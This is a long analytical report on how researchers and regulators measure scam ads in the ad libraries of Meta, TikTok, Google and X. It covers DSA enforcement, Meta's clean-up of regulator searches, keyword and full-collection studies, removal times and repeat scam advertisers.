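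Two changes to the library also reduced the number of scams a search would find. Searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out scam ads that Meta has already taken down. Users can change the filter, but in the EU the library no longer shows the content of those ads. Meta also made its systems recheck every ad that came up in a new search, so they could catch scams that the earlier review had missed.

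Meta staff check the ad library for scams because, according to Meta's Andy Stone, when fewer appear there, fewer are on the platform. He said the practice was not misleading because Meta was removing the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called it "regulatory theater".

Stone is right that the deletions did some good, because they protected people who would have seen those ads. Meta also had good reason to search its own library for scams. But Stone's inference that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform is much weaker. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and 500 contain words that regulators search for. If staff delete those 500, the regulators find nothing, but 95% of the scam ads are still running. The search results would reflect the whole platform only if Meta looked just as hard for the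 other 9,500.

The documents also show that Meta was concerned with appearances. If staff only wanted to remove as many scam ads as possible, they would have had little reason to imitate regulators' searches in particular. The most frequent searches might lead to the most harmful ads, but the documents Horwitz quotes do not give this as the reason. They also record that staff were pleased that speakers at a London anti-scam conference in March 2025 rarely criticised Meta.

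This makes it hard to trust a downward trend in keyword searches of Meta's library from 2024 onwards. If a regulator searched for the same ten phrases every month and found fewer and fewer scam ads, scams might have declined, or Meta's staff might have been searching for the same phrases and removing the ads they found. A study that included older results could also show a false drop when the library's default changed. Because Meta rechecks the ads a search brings up, a researcher's first search can reduce what the second one finds.

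An upward trend is better evidence because all these practices lower the count, though a rise could also mean that Meta had scaled back the clean-up. A large number of scam ads found on a single day is still good evidence that review missed at least that many. Horwitz's report is based on internal documents. ÖIAT cites it when remarking that scam ads may have been deliberately cleared from the library, so that remark is not independent confirmation.

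Researchers can make their searches harder to anticipate by using unusual phrases, keeping the list private and changing it often, but this makes it difficult to compare one month with the next. A better check would use a browser extension, like the one Benzaamia and colleagues used, to collect ads that users saw and then look for those ads in the library, because Meta cannot predict them from a list of keywords. ÖIAT recommends regular independent checks of this kind. These checks need many volunteers, and people willing to install the extension may not be the ones scammers target.

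### Enforcing the duty to keep a library

The Commission has acted against X and TikTok over their ad libraries. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. The fine covered breaches involving X's ad library, its sale of "verified" badges without meaningful checks, and its failure to give researchers access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

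X's ad library lacked basic information such as an ad's content, its subject and who had paid for it, and search delays made it difficult to use, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* from Poland's communications regulator, UKE. Those faults would prevent almost any study of scam ads, because a researcher who can't see an ad or its subject can't tell whether it is a scam.

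X had 90 working days to fix its ad library, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). If X keeps to that schedule, its library will meet the requirements in about January 2027, three years after the investigation began. X is also challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

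TikTok avoided a fine. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's ad library lacked information on ads' content, targeting and buyers and was hard to search. TikTok offered commitments, which the Commission made binding on the day it fined X. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, TikTok promised to show each ad in full as it appears in users' feeds, including the link. Researchers studying scams can use the links to connect ads from different accounts that lead to the same site. TikTok also agreed to update its library within 24 hours, give more detail on targeting and reach, and add search options.

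The deadlines for these changes ranged from two to twelve months, with the last in December 2026. When ÖIAT checked in April, more than four months in, TikTok had made none of the changes.

As of April 2026, the Commission had not found that Meta's or Google's library broke Article 39, although Google's offers no keyword search. ÖIAT wants the Commission to treat searching by advertiser alone as insufficient. The case against Meta's clean-up would be harder to make, because Article 39 requires a library to drop the content of ads that the platform has removed. A regulator would probably have to argue that a search tool is not "reliable", as the article requires, if its operator clears the results it expects officials to see.

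## How many scam ads the library studies found

To count the scam ads in an ad library, researchers draw a sample of ads, decide which are scams, check where the links lead and add up how many people the scams reached. How they draw the sample largely determines what the total means.

### Three ways to draw the sample

Most researchers start by searching the library for phrases that scammers use. This gives them a number of scam ads but not the total number of ads running at the time, so they can't work out what share were scams. The search also misses scams that use other words, so the count is only a minimum, provided the ads in it are correctly labeled as scams.

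Other researchers start with suspicious advertisers and collect everything those advertisers ran. This shows how one operation works and what it spent, but it also can't show how common scam advertisers are, because the researchers chose the advertisers for being suspicious. Researchers can measure a share if they define a group first and check all of it. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found 63 fake-benefit advertisers among Facebook's 300 biggest spenders on political and social ads, or about one in five, according to a press report stored in the AI Incident Database. That share covers only big spenders in one category of American advertising.

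The third method is to collect every ad from a given period and label them all. Only this method gives researchers the total they need to calculate what share of ads are scams. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that it became possible for Meta in August 2023, when the company began archiving every ad shown in the EU. But even a complete collection contains only ads that passed review and reached someone, so it can't show how many scam ads review stopped.

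Because of cloaking, researchers can't rely on the landing page to label an ad. They judge the ad by its text, the advertiser's name and the web address, or compare the address with a list of known scam sites. Adding up reach is easier, but the total can count the same person more than once. If two scam ads each reach the same 1,000 people, their combined reach is 2,000.

### The study for the Austrian regulator

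In the most detailed keyword study, *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) looked for scam and misleading ads shown to Austrians on Facebook and Instagram. KommAustria, the regulator that enforces the DSA in Austria, commissioned the study. All three researchers work at ÖIAT, which also tested the ad libraries for compliance with Article 39.

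The researchers began with scams that the public had reported to Watchlist Internet, ÖIAT's fraud-warning site, and tried searches for others. When a phrase turned up scam ads, they took new phrases from those advertisers' other ads and searched again, until they found no new phrases. This gave them about 95 keywords for eight kinds of scheme. A program then ran the keywords through the library's API and collected matching ads shown between September and November 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand, discarding ads that clearly came from legitimate companies.

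| Scheme | Ads | Reach in the EU | Reach in Austria | EU reach per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 448,699 | 620.6 million | 64.8 million | 1,380 |
| Investment fraud | 83,216 | 126.7 million | 22.0 million | 1,520 |
| Fake shops imitating brands | 28,276 | 65.9 million | 2.0 million | 2,330 |
| Dubious dietary supplements | 27,171 | 53.8 million | 10.9 million | 1,980 |
| Job fraud | 18,140 | 17.3 million | 15.8 million | 950 |
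| Subscription traps | 17,779 | 102.4 million | 2.9 million | 5,760 |
| Ghost stores | 9,955 | 21.4 million | 4.8 million | 2,150 |
| Loan fraud | 805 | 0.2 million | 0.1 million | 290 |
| Total | 634,041 | 1,008.3 million | 123.2 million | 1,590 |

Ghost stores are online shops that pose as local family businesses, often ones that are closing down, and ship poor-quality goods from abroad. Subscription traps offer something such as a cheap IQ test and hide the recurring charge. Auer and colleagues note that some of these offers are misleading but not criminal, so the total includes more than fraud in the strict sense.

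The total of 634,000 ads is partly an extrapolation. A broader search for gambling ads would have exceeded Meta's API request limit, so the researchers used only four keywords. For one of them, the game "Chicken Road", they collected one week of ads and multiplied by 13 to cover three months. If they scaled up the whole gambling figure this way, they found only about 35,000 gambling ads. The other seven schemes total about 185,000 ads with an EU reach of 388 million, which are safer numbers to quote.

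Auer and colleagues call their figures a conservative lower bound. That is fair in that they missed some ads for the seven schemes, but they may also have labeled honest ads as scams. The phrase "no experience needed" produced 89% of the job-fraud ads, and plenty of honest employers use it. Since the researchers dropped only ads that were clearly legitimate, some doubtful ones probably stayed in. However, Meta had already removed 62.4% of all the ads for breaking its rules, which suggests that the labels were mostly right.

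The counts depend heavily on a few keywords that happened to work well. Searches for four phrases, including "AI trading" and the name of the German podcast "Hoss & Hopf", found over 90% of the investment ads. A search for "Lidl discount" found 86% of the fake-shop ads. The researchers say they may have found so few loan-fraud ads because they knew little at the outset about how such ads are worded.

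Keyword counts are a poor way to follow a scam over time. In an earlier study, ÖIAT found 4,632 problematic supplement ads on Meta's platforms between January and July 2025, or about 660 a month. The KommAustria study found about 9,000 a month that autumn. Supplement scams may have grown, but the earlier study concentrated on ads misusing doctors' names, while 78% of the autumn ads came from one keyword. That keyword was the name of a television show in which start-ups pitch to investors.

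### The celebrities whose names found nothing

Auer and colleagues had to drop several well-known celebrities from their investment keywords because searching for the names returned no ads, even though they knew such ads existed. They do not list the names. Their one example, an ad from an account called Sorglode, promised to reveal where the money of René Benko, a bankrupt Austrian property tycoon, had really gone. The ad appeared when they searched for the account, but not when they searched for phrases from its text.

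The researchers could not tell whether this was a technical fault or a deliberate restriction. They suspect a deliberate restriction because of Meta's documented clean-up of search results, but a clean-up that deleted the ads would have removed this one from the library, where it still appears under its account name. A broken index or a trick in how the scammers entered the text would explain it at least as well.

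Whatever the cause, the study undercounts the ads most people think of as AI scams. Searches for some celebrities, including the politician Herbert Kickl and the newsreader Armin Wolf, did work, so the investment figure includes some celebrity-bait ads. The number of missing ads is unknown. In early 2024, Watchlist Internet found 9,000 Meta ads that misused the names and pictures of 25 Austrian celebrities, with a daily reach of about 200,000 in Austria.

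### Who saw the Austrian ads

The advertisers aimed 93% of the ads at both men and women, and 64% at the standard age range of 18 to 65. But men made up 71% of the investment ads' reach in Austria, and people aged 45 or over made up 74% of the supplement ads' reach. Either Meta's software directed the ads to people likely to respond, or the scammers used targeting that the library doesn't show, such as interests. An honest advertiser selling shares or vitamins would probably see a similar pattern.

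### Gen Digital's count of 14.5 million ads

Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast antivirus software, tried to collect every ad with English text that was running, or had recently run, on Meta's platforms in the EU and the UK. For *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues, 2026), it used Meta's API every day for 23 days and gathered 14.57 million ads with 10.76 billion impressions. It checked the ads' links against its own threat data and classed an ad as a scam if it led to a fraudulent shop, a phishing site (one that steals passwords or card details), malicious software or a similar threat.

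By this test, 4.51 million of the ads, or 30.99%, were scams. They drew 304 million impressions, only 2.8% of the total. The headline of Gen's report, "Nearly one in three Meta ads found to point to a scam", refers to the share of ads, not impressions.

Both figures can be true because scam ads were much smaller than other ads. Let *p* be the share of ads that are scams, *a* the average number of impressions per scam ad and *b* the average for all other ads. Then

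share of impressions = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The scam ads in Gen's study averaged about 67 impressions each, and the other ads about 1,040. Out of every 100 ads, the 31 scams would therefore draw about 2,100 impressions and the other 69 about 72,000, which again gives scams 2.8% of impressions.

The difference likely has several causes. Scammers upload huge numbers of near-identical ads and spend little on each, while a large retailer may put a big budget behind a handful. Meta also removes some scam ads before many people see them, and its penalty bids make it harder for suspected scammers to win auctions. Gen's data can't separate these causes.

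The Austrian study has a small example of the same effect. One payer, listed in the library as "1", paid for 11,712 job-fraud ads, 65% of the total. Those ads had an EU reach of just under 600,000, about 3% of the reach of all the job-fraud ads.

The 2.8% is the better measure of how often users see a scam. The 31% is more useful for judging ad review, since all 4.51 million ads had passed the first check and started running. It still doesn't give the catch rate, because the library leaves out the scam ads that Meta stopped at submission.

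Corrons and colleagues also report that ten advertisers placed 56% of the scam ads, and conclude that a few operators caused most of the harm they observed. Their impression figures don't support this. Those ten advertisers drew 58 million impressions, or 19% of the scam total (40% if the 58 million covers only the EU, which Gen doesn't specify). Without their scam ads, the share of ads that were scams would drop from 31% to about 16%, but the share of impressions that went to scams would drop only from 2.8% to 2.3%. A single operation that uploads many ads can therefore greatly raise the share of ads that are scams with little effect on how often users see them.

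### How far to trust Gen's figures

Gen sells protection against online threats, so it benefits when people worry about them. That is a reason to examine how it labelled the ads, but its report includes little detail about this and no error rate. The category "e-commerce scams" could cover anything from a shop that never delivers to one that is merely slow and overpriced.

Labelling errors matter more for the smaller figure. If Gen wrongly flagged honest ads that together drew 1% of all honest impressions, those ads would account for about 105 million impressions, a third of its scam total. A few mislabelled ads from a big brand could draw that many without noticeably changing the 31%.

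Gen's test may also have missed many scam ads. Auer and colleagues found that 87% of the investment-fraud ads still running led to Facebook Messenger instead of a website, as did 58% of the job-fraud ads. A Messenger link doesn't match any scam site, so Gen's method would probably count the ad as harmless. Its count may therefore badly underrepresent investment scams, which take the most money.

Gen's sample is also limited to English-language ads, so it leaves out a German bakery that advertises in German but includes a Hong Kong operation that runs English-language shops for all of Europe. The share of scams among all ads in the EU could therefore be lower than 31%, although the Austrian study shows that scammers write in German too. Just over half of Gen's scam impressions were in the UK, which has less than a sixth of the EU's population. The figures are best read as describing Britain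 and English-language advertising elsewhere in Europe.

The "impressions" are probably reach, which is what Meta's library gives for ordinary commercial ads. The Austrian researchers also call their summed reach "impressions" in places. Real impressions would be higher, but the 2.8% would still be about right if people saw scam ads and honest ads equally often.

### Permit scams in the United States

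Meta's US library keeps only political ads once they stop running, so American researchers can't collect everything and tend to study one kind of scam in depth. One example is *Grandma got her gun* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that works mainly on extremism. The study identified more than 20 pages that had spent over $3.1 million on Facebook and Instagram ads for permits to carry a concealed gun. Most of the ads promoted a national permit, which does not exist. The pages ran thousands of ads over the past year and reached millions of users. At least ten of the pages appeared to belong to a single network.

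Many of the ads targeted veterans and the elderly, and many invoked veterans' service or warned of home invasions and terrorist cells. ISD thinks all the ads probably broke Meta's rules on scams. The count shows that many of these ads got past review, and the spending shows that the business was worth continuing. ISD reports no total number of ads to compare with, so the count does not show what share of gun-related ads, or of any other ads, were scams.

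### None of these studies counted AI-made ads

| Study | How the researchers chose ads | Scam ads found | Prevalence | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auer and colleagues | About 95 keywords, three months | 634,041, mostly extrapolated | Not possible to estimate | Not counted |
| Corrons and colleagues | All English-text ads collected in 23 days, EU and UK | 4.51 million | 31% of ads, 2.8% of impressions | Not counted |
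| ISD | More than 20 pages advertising gun permits | Thousands | Not possible to estimate | "In some cases" |
| Tech Transparency Project | Big spenders on US political ads | About 150,000 political ads by 63 advertisers | About one in five of the top 300 spenders | Some deepfakes, no share |

To learn what part AI plays, Auer and colleagues looked closely at ten ads for each scheme, 80 in all. They found deepfake videos of the investment commentator Philip Hopf, AI-made doctors in white coats and invented experts explaining IQ scores. They don't give a percentage, and one based on these ads would mean little because they chose them for variety and from the most frequent and far-reaching ads. Searching for words like "AI trading" doesn't show how many ads were made with AI either, because those ads promote AI as the secret of a trading scheme, and a scammer can write one without using AI.

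ISD found AI images and cloned voices impersonating police officers, celebrities and elected officials, but did not say how often they appeared. Gen looked only at links. It says scammers use deepfakes, but bases this on its earlier research into cryptocurrency fraud.

The number of AI-made scam ads in any library is therefore unknown, as is the proportion that review catches. Gen could narrow the first gap fairly easily by drawing 1,000 of its 4.51 million scam ads at random and having people examine each one. The estimated AI-made share would be accurate to within about three percentage points, apart from any deepfakes the reviewers failed to recognise. Gen would also need copies of the images and videos from before Meta removed the ads. Sampling by impressions as well as by ads would be useful, because one deepfake with a million views matters more than a thousand that nobody saw.

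### Meta's own estimates

Meta can see every impression, and its internal estimates are far higher than any outside count. According to a December 2024 document described in Reuters stories reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, its platforms showed users "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, about 15 billion times a day. Meta had about 3.48 billion daily users in mid-2025, so the average user would see about four such ads a day.

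Gen's UK total comes to about 7 million a day, or one scam ad every ten days for each of the country's 69 million residents. The Austrian figures, including the extrapolated gambling ads, come to about one a week per resident. Meta's estimate is about 30 to 40 times higher than either.

Part of the gap comes from the units, since Meta counted impressions and the outside researchers added up reach. Not every resident uses Facebook or Instagram, which narrows the gap a little further. The researchers also missed scams, as the Messenger links and the missing celebrities show. And Meta's figure is a worldwide average, so users in Britain and Austria may see fewer scam ads than people elsewhere. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, or roughly $1.30 per thousand impressions. That price is low, which may be because many of the ads appeared in countries where advertising costs little.

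Reuters does not report how many ads Meta shows in total, so the 15 billion figure can't be used to calculate what share of them are high-risk scams. The share would be about 9% if the average user saw 50 ads a day, and about 3% if the average were 150.

Meta's best-known estimate, that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue ($16 billion), can't be compared directly with either of Gen's percentages, because it is a projection of revenue and covers more than scams. People often drop these qualifications when they repeat the estimate. For example, *New Scam Offers 'Nationwide' Concealed Carry Permit* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a passage from ISD's summary in which Meta actually earned 10% of its revenue this way. The $7 billion from higher-risk scam ads, about 4% of 2024 revenue, is a better figure for fraud alone.

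Meta spokesperson Andy Stone objected that the estimate included many legitimate ads. This is plausible, because a model built to find every suspicious ad will also flag legitimate ones, and staff arguing for more safety spending had no reason to trim the total. Stone said Meta had later found a lower share, but he declined to give it. Managers evidently thought the 10.1% was good enough to plan with, since they based their targets on it. Even if half of the $16 billion came from legitimate ads, about $8 billion would remain. Stone specifically criticized the revenue estimate, and Reuters reports no separate correction to the 15 billion figure.

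Meta's staff also estimated internally that there were 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and hoax listings on Facebook Marketplace. That is more than the number of scam ads. In May 2025 they estimated that the company's platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Neither estimate measures how many victims started from an ad.

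An internal Meta review in April 2025 of forums where scammers discuss their trade concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Reuters found no explanation in the document. Outsiders can't easily test the claim because Google's ad library has no keyword search, and no study of Google's ads matches the scale of Gen's.

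## How long scam ads stay up and how often they return

Counting the scam ads in a library doesn't show how long each one ran or whether the platform already knew who was behind it. An ad that runs for an hour usually does much less harm than one that runs for a month, and removing an ad achieves little if the same operation returns the next day.

Researchers can measure the persistence of scam ads by how long a platform takes to remove them, the share it never removes, or the share that come from an operation already reported to it. A platform that removed every scam ad within an hour but let the same reported sellers return each morning would do well on the first two measures and badly on the third.

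### Time until removal

Averaging the lifetimes of only the scam ads that a platform removes during a study makes removal look faster than it is, because the longest-lasting ads are still running when the study ends and are left out of the average.

Suppose a researcher follows 100 scam ads from the day each one starts. Sixty start two weeks before the study ends, and forty start one week before. The platform removes half of each group within a week, then 6 of the 30 remaining older ads in their second week. Half of all the ads are still up after a week, even though 50 of the 56 removals, or 89%, happen within a week.

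Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, solves this by counting each ad only for as long as someone was watching it. All 100 ads count towards the first week. Only the 30 older ads that were still up count towards the second, because the study ended before the newer ones got that far. The share still up is then

(1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

where *n* is the number of ads up and under observation at the start of each period and *d* is the number the platform removed during it. Here that gives (1 − 50/100) × (1 − 6/30), so 40% of ads last more than two weeks. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It assumes that the ads the researcher stops watching would have fared like the rest, which would be wrong if, for example, scammers tended to withdraw ads just before the platform caught them.

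Ads that the platform removed before the study began cause the opposite error. Suppose ten scam ads start every day, and the platform removes nine of them within a day and the tenth after 30 days. A researcher who searches on any one day will find that day's nine short-lived ads and 30 long-lived ones. About 77% of the ads in that sample will last a month, compared with only 10% of all the ads that start. The calculation above can't correct for ads the researcher never saw. Collecting new ads every day, or several times a day, is the best remedy.

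Ad libraries can be missing many ads. *Clickbait Cures* (2026), by Reset Tech, a group that investigates online manipulation, covers Facebook ads for unregulated health supplements. By March 2026, Meta's library no longer showed 45% of the 206,405 ads in the study that had started since March 2025, so a researcher who started looking then would have missed them. Some of these ads may have broken Meta's rules, in which case EU law requires the library to drop their content.

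None of the studies of Meta's ads gives a reliable figure for how long a typical scam ad lasts. The Tech Transparency Project found that Meta let ads for fake benefits run for "days or weeks", but Meta's ad library often didn't make clear when Meta had removed an ad.

An older audit of Twitter (now X) avoided both errors by checking every ad after the same interval. Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, took a live random sample of 1% of all tweets in the second half of 2022, picked out 34,606 ads and checked each again two weeks later. Of the ads that broke Twitter's ban on sexual content, 37% were still up. The audit doesn't show when during the two weeks the others disappeared, and advertisers may have deleted some themselves. The 37% figure also covers only sexual content, which is easier to recognise than fraud.

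The time until removal doesn't measure how many people saw an ad before it was taken down. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied 30 advertisers who offered fake Medicare benefits on Facebook. The ads that Meta removed had already appeared 72 million times, according to ABC Tech's *Meta Medicare scam ads targeting seniors face scrutiny* (2026). A popular ad removed within a day may reach more people than a rarely shown ad that stays up for a week.

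### The share a platform never removes

"Never removed" means that the ad was still up when the researchers last checked. Meta had taken no action on 14% of the ads in an audit that Indicator published in September 2026, but some of those ads may have been only days old, and Meta said it would review them.

It can also be hard to tell whether a platform removed an ad. Reset Tech found that 67% of its 350,548 health ads were no longer viewable in Meta's library. For 22% of the total, a notice said that the ad had broken the rules or that Meta had disabled the account or page behind it. For the other 45%, the notice said only that the ad was no longer available, so those ads may have reached the end of their budgets. Meta's removal rate could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 67%. These aren't all scam ads, either. Health authorities had flagged about a fifth of the 390 advertised products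 as illegal or dangerous, and Reset Tech does not claim that the rest are.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by reporting ads and recording what the platform does. For *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC and 13 national groups sent Meta, TikTok and Google 893 reports about financial ads they considered clearly illegal.

| Platform | Reports | Taken down | Rejected | Ignored | Gone before review |
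|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 | 216 | 90 | 51 |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 | 74 | 73 | 134 |
| Google | 30 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 893 | 243 | 297 | 168 | 185 |

The platforms took down 27% of the ads, or 34% excluding ads that disappeared before review. Google's 60% takedown rate is based on only 30 reports, too few to show that Google does better.

These percentages may understate how many ads the platforms eventually removed. The groups reported four ads from a Facebook advertiser called "Fast Loan", and Meta took down one. When the groups checked a couple of weeks later, the library listed three of the four as removed for breaking the rules. BEUC says more than 300 of the reported ads remained active on Meta, but it counted all rejected and ignored reports, so the figure probably includes some ads that Meta removed later. The groups also judged for themselves which ads were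 illegal, and a platform might reasonably have disagreed about some of them. An ad for "fast cash" can break consumer credit law without being a scam.

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that studies disinformation, had much more success. It is a trusted flagger, an organisation approved under the DSA whose reports platforms must prioritise. Between April and December 2025 it sent Meta 1,476 reports covering 26,255 Facebook pages, and Meta removed 99.8% of them, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Debunk.org estimates that the pages had run about 5.9 million ads. Meta took 75 hours on average to decide after a report, but the ads could already have been running for weeks.

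The gap between the 27% and 99.8% removal rates has several possible causes. Debunk.org reported whole pages involved in scams such as police impersonation and fake doctors, where the evidence was probably overwhelming, while many of BEUC's examples were loan ads. The reporter's status matters too. In BEUC's study, Meta took down almost all the ads that trusted flaggers reported, so reports from other groups and ordinary users must have led to removal less often than Meta's overall rate of 29%. The trusted flaggers may have chosen clearer cases, but a report from an ordinary user evidently gets less attention.

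Debunk.org's total is also hard to reconcile with Meta's proactive rate of 92%. That rate implies that Meta removed only about 13 million scam ads worldwide in 2025 after a report, and Debunk.org's 5.9 million would be nearly half of them. It is more likely that Meta doesn't count every ad on a reported page as reported, or puts many of the gambling ads in another category, than that a small Lithuanian group was responsible for such a large share. If Meta counts ads that disappear along with a reported page as its own finds, the 92% is too high.

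### Ads from sellers the platform already knew about

Indicator's audit covered ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn photos of real people into fake nude or sexual images without their consent. The apps aren't necessarily scams, since they may do what they promise. But Meta bans these ads, and in June 2025 it announced it was building technology to detect them.

This makes them a useful test of ad review. A reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the offer is honest, as with an investment ad, or whether the rules cover it, as with most of the scams that Singapore's police sent to Meta. Journalists had also identified many of the sellers, so Meta could check new ads against a list of names and web addresses. A system that can't stop these ads is unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar scam.

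Indicator found that at least 11,336 nudify ads had appeared on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on the remaining 1,616. At least 5,909 of the 11,336 ads (52%) promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta.

Even if all 1,616 ads that Meta did not remove came from these known sellers, it must have removed at least 4,293 of the 5,909. Meta's systems or staff therefore acted against most of these ads, but only after the ads had started running, even though neither the rule nor the seller's identity was in doubt.

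The 52% is the share of ads that came from sellers already reported to Meta, not the share of reported sellers who came back. It would be about the same if Meta had driven away 95 of every 100 reported sellers and the other five bought half of all the ads. The figure would be too high if Indicator found many of the ads by searching for names it already had, or if some ran before Meta received those names. It would be too low if known sellers had changed both their website and their publisher name, because they would then be counted as new.

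The Tech Transparency Project identified 63 advertisers promoting fake benefits, and 30 of them were still advertising on 30 September 2025. Meta had removed ads from all 63 in the previous year. The figure is that high partly because the project counted having ads removed for deceptive practices as one of its five tests for calling an advertiser a scammer. Even so, Meta had evidence against all 30 that were still buying ads.

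Meta had disabled 35 of the accounts, but six of them had each spent more than $1 million by then. One, Freedom Asset Advocates, had spent over $1.5 million. It ran the same ad about Social Security ten times, and Meta removed nine and left the tenth up.

CCDH's study found the same pattern among Medicare advertisers, who had an average of 151 ads removed each and kept running new ones, according to All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors*. The ads appeared 215 million times in one year, nearly six times the total for all earlier years on record. The average of 151 removals is far above the eight-strike limit for small advertisers in Meta's internal documents, though a removal may not always count as a strike.

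Reset Tech's study covered far more advertisers, with health ads from 22,320 Facebook pages. Meta had banned 5,339 of those pages, or 24%. Some of the 22,320 pages belonged to networks of automatically created pages that Reset Tech had exposed earlier. Reset Tech identified one network in 2023, and 219 of its 293 pages that had run health ads still existed in March 2026, as did 360 of 713 from another network. These pages were not necessarily still buying ads.

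TikTok and Google also left repeat advertisers in place. BEUC's groups reported 20 advertisers to Google, which had removed three by the end of March 2026. They also reported nine "fast cash" ads from one company to TikTok, which removed one. TikTok's library listed the account that uploaded that ad as suspended, but still showed the company as an active advertiser. According to BEUC, the transparency reports of Meta, TikTok and Google all list zero suspensions of repeat offenders. The platforms may be suspending accounts under their own rules and leaving those out of the DSA figure, but then the figure can't be used to check how they treat repeat offenders.

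### Why removing an ad leaves the operation intact

An ad is usually the cheapest part of a scam and the easiest to replace. In the Scam Empire files, the call centres left ad buying to affiliates. When an ad was removed, an affiliate lost some traffic, but the landing page, sales staff and payment system stayed in place.

Banning the account as well as removing the ad does more, but a scammer may have other accounts ready. The network that Reset Tech identified in 2023 had over 242,000 pages, nearly all of them dormant. If Meta had banned all 293 pages that ran health ads, more than 99.8% of the network would have remained. Pages in other groups started advertising at about the same time, and pages from different networks later took over from them.

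One operator can also look like several unrelated advertisers. *Scammers Post Meta Ads Offering Free Phones and Financial Aid*, by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes seven Facebook pages and accounts that shared a business address in Pasadena, California. Someone reviewing them one at a time would have seen seven small advertisers. About 25 of the Tech Transparency Project's 63 advertisers named the same organisation, American Relief Programs, as the buyer of their ads. The name may be invented, but Meta could have used it to find the others after catching one.

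Scammers also take over honest people's pages. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that a network responsible for roughly 100,000 misleading political ads had taken over the page of a weather forecaster called Klotz and run more than 300 ads on it. Klotz was locked out and didn't know about the ads until ProPublica called. Reset Tech found 83 pages that seemed to be stolen, including the official page of an Indian film. Because these pages have an honest history, a review system that relies on an advertiser's record may treat them as low-risk. Banning them is also less attractive, because the owner who would lose the page is another victim.

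Near-identical copies get through because platforms often judge them separately. CCDH found 86 identical ads, of which Meta had rejected 48 and allowed 38. Even a reviewer that caught 95% of scam ads, judging each copy independently, would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 copies of the Medicare ad that the Tech Transparency Project found. A platform can avoid this by applying one verdict to every copy, as Google did with similar images in 2024, or by banning the advertiser after a few rejections. Many copies would be easy to match, since about 64% of the sexual ads left up on Twitter followed one simple template.

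A scammer can change the landing page after the platform approves the ad, so the platform has to keep checking the page while the ad runs.

For these reasons, platforms would probably do better to act on what an operation's ads have in common, such as the web address, the named buyer or the product. Reset Tech found most of the later ads by searching Meta's library for product names, and it recommends that Meta do the same routinely. It also found about 1,800 pages named after the products, of which 1,650 were still listed as active advertisers. Most had never run an ad or had none on view, so Meta could ban them before they did harm.

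It isn't clear how well removing pages in bulk works. Debunk.org's reports led Meta to remove 12,160 pages linked to illegal gambling, including some that advertised the game "Chicken Road". Auer and colleagues estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of gambling ads in autumn 2025, most of them for the same game. The removals and the estimate cover overlapping periods, so nobody can tell how many of those ads came from replacement pages. Debunk.org or Meta could find out by counting the ads for a few months after each large removal.

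### Whether scammers' adaptation explains the repeats

Meta told Indicator that the nudify ads were another case of criminals changing their tactics to get around moderation. It gave The New York Times a similar answer about the political ads and added that it enforced its rules vigorously. The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google 'profited from adverts for illegal medicines', report claims* (2026) reports that both companies said they take swift action to remove content and ban advertisers.

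Scammers keep changing their methods, so platforms will always miss some ads. In 2024 most of the health ads used the same few slogans, and "Why are the pharmacies silent?" appeared in every official EU language. By 2025 the wording was more varied, and Reset Tech's researchers had to search for product names instead. Meta has also improved, since a larger share of the health ads had disappeared than in Reset Tech's 2024 study.

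But adaptation mainly explains why review misses sellers it can't recognise. More than half of the ads Indicator examined promoted websites or publishers whose names Meta already had. In October 2024, the Tech Transparency Project published the wording and links that one scam network used in its ads' disclaimers, yet advertisers such as "Hannah Grace" were still using matching disclaimers in 2025. Hannah Grace spent more than $600,000 in three months and kept advertising after Meta removed dozens of its ads. Meta banned 24% of the health-ad pages and Google removed three out of 20 advertisers, which fits poorly with the promise to ban advertisers.

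Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said the company had removed the health ads in Reset Tech's study, according to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026). However, pages that remain active can run new ads. Reset Tech's *Clickbait Cures* (2024), an earlier note with the same title as the study, had already criticised Meta for removing ads while leaving the pages active.

Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, says Meta "has the technology to stop these ads before they upload" but doesn't use it because it would lose revenue. Her group reported in July 2026 that thousands of nudify ads carried the name of GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. The internal documents on revenue limits and protected Chinese agencies make Paul's explanation plausible, but they predate these ads. Indicator could link only about 40 of its 11,336 ads to GatherOne,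 so special treatment for that agency can't explain most of them. Careless matching of new ads against old reports would also let reported ads return.

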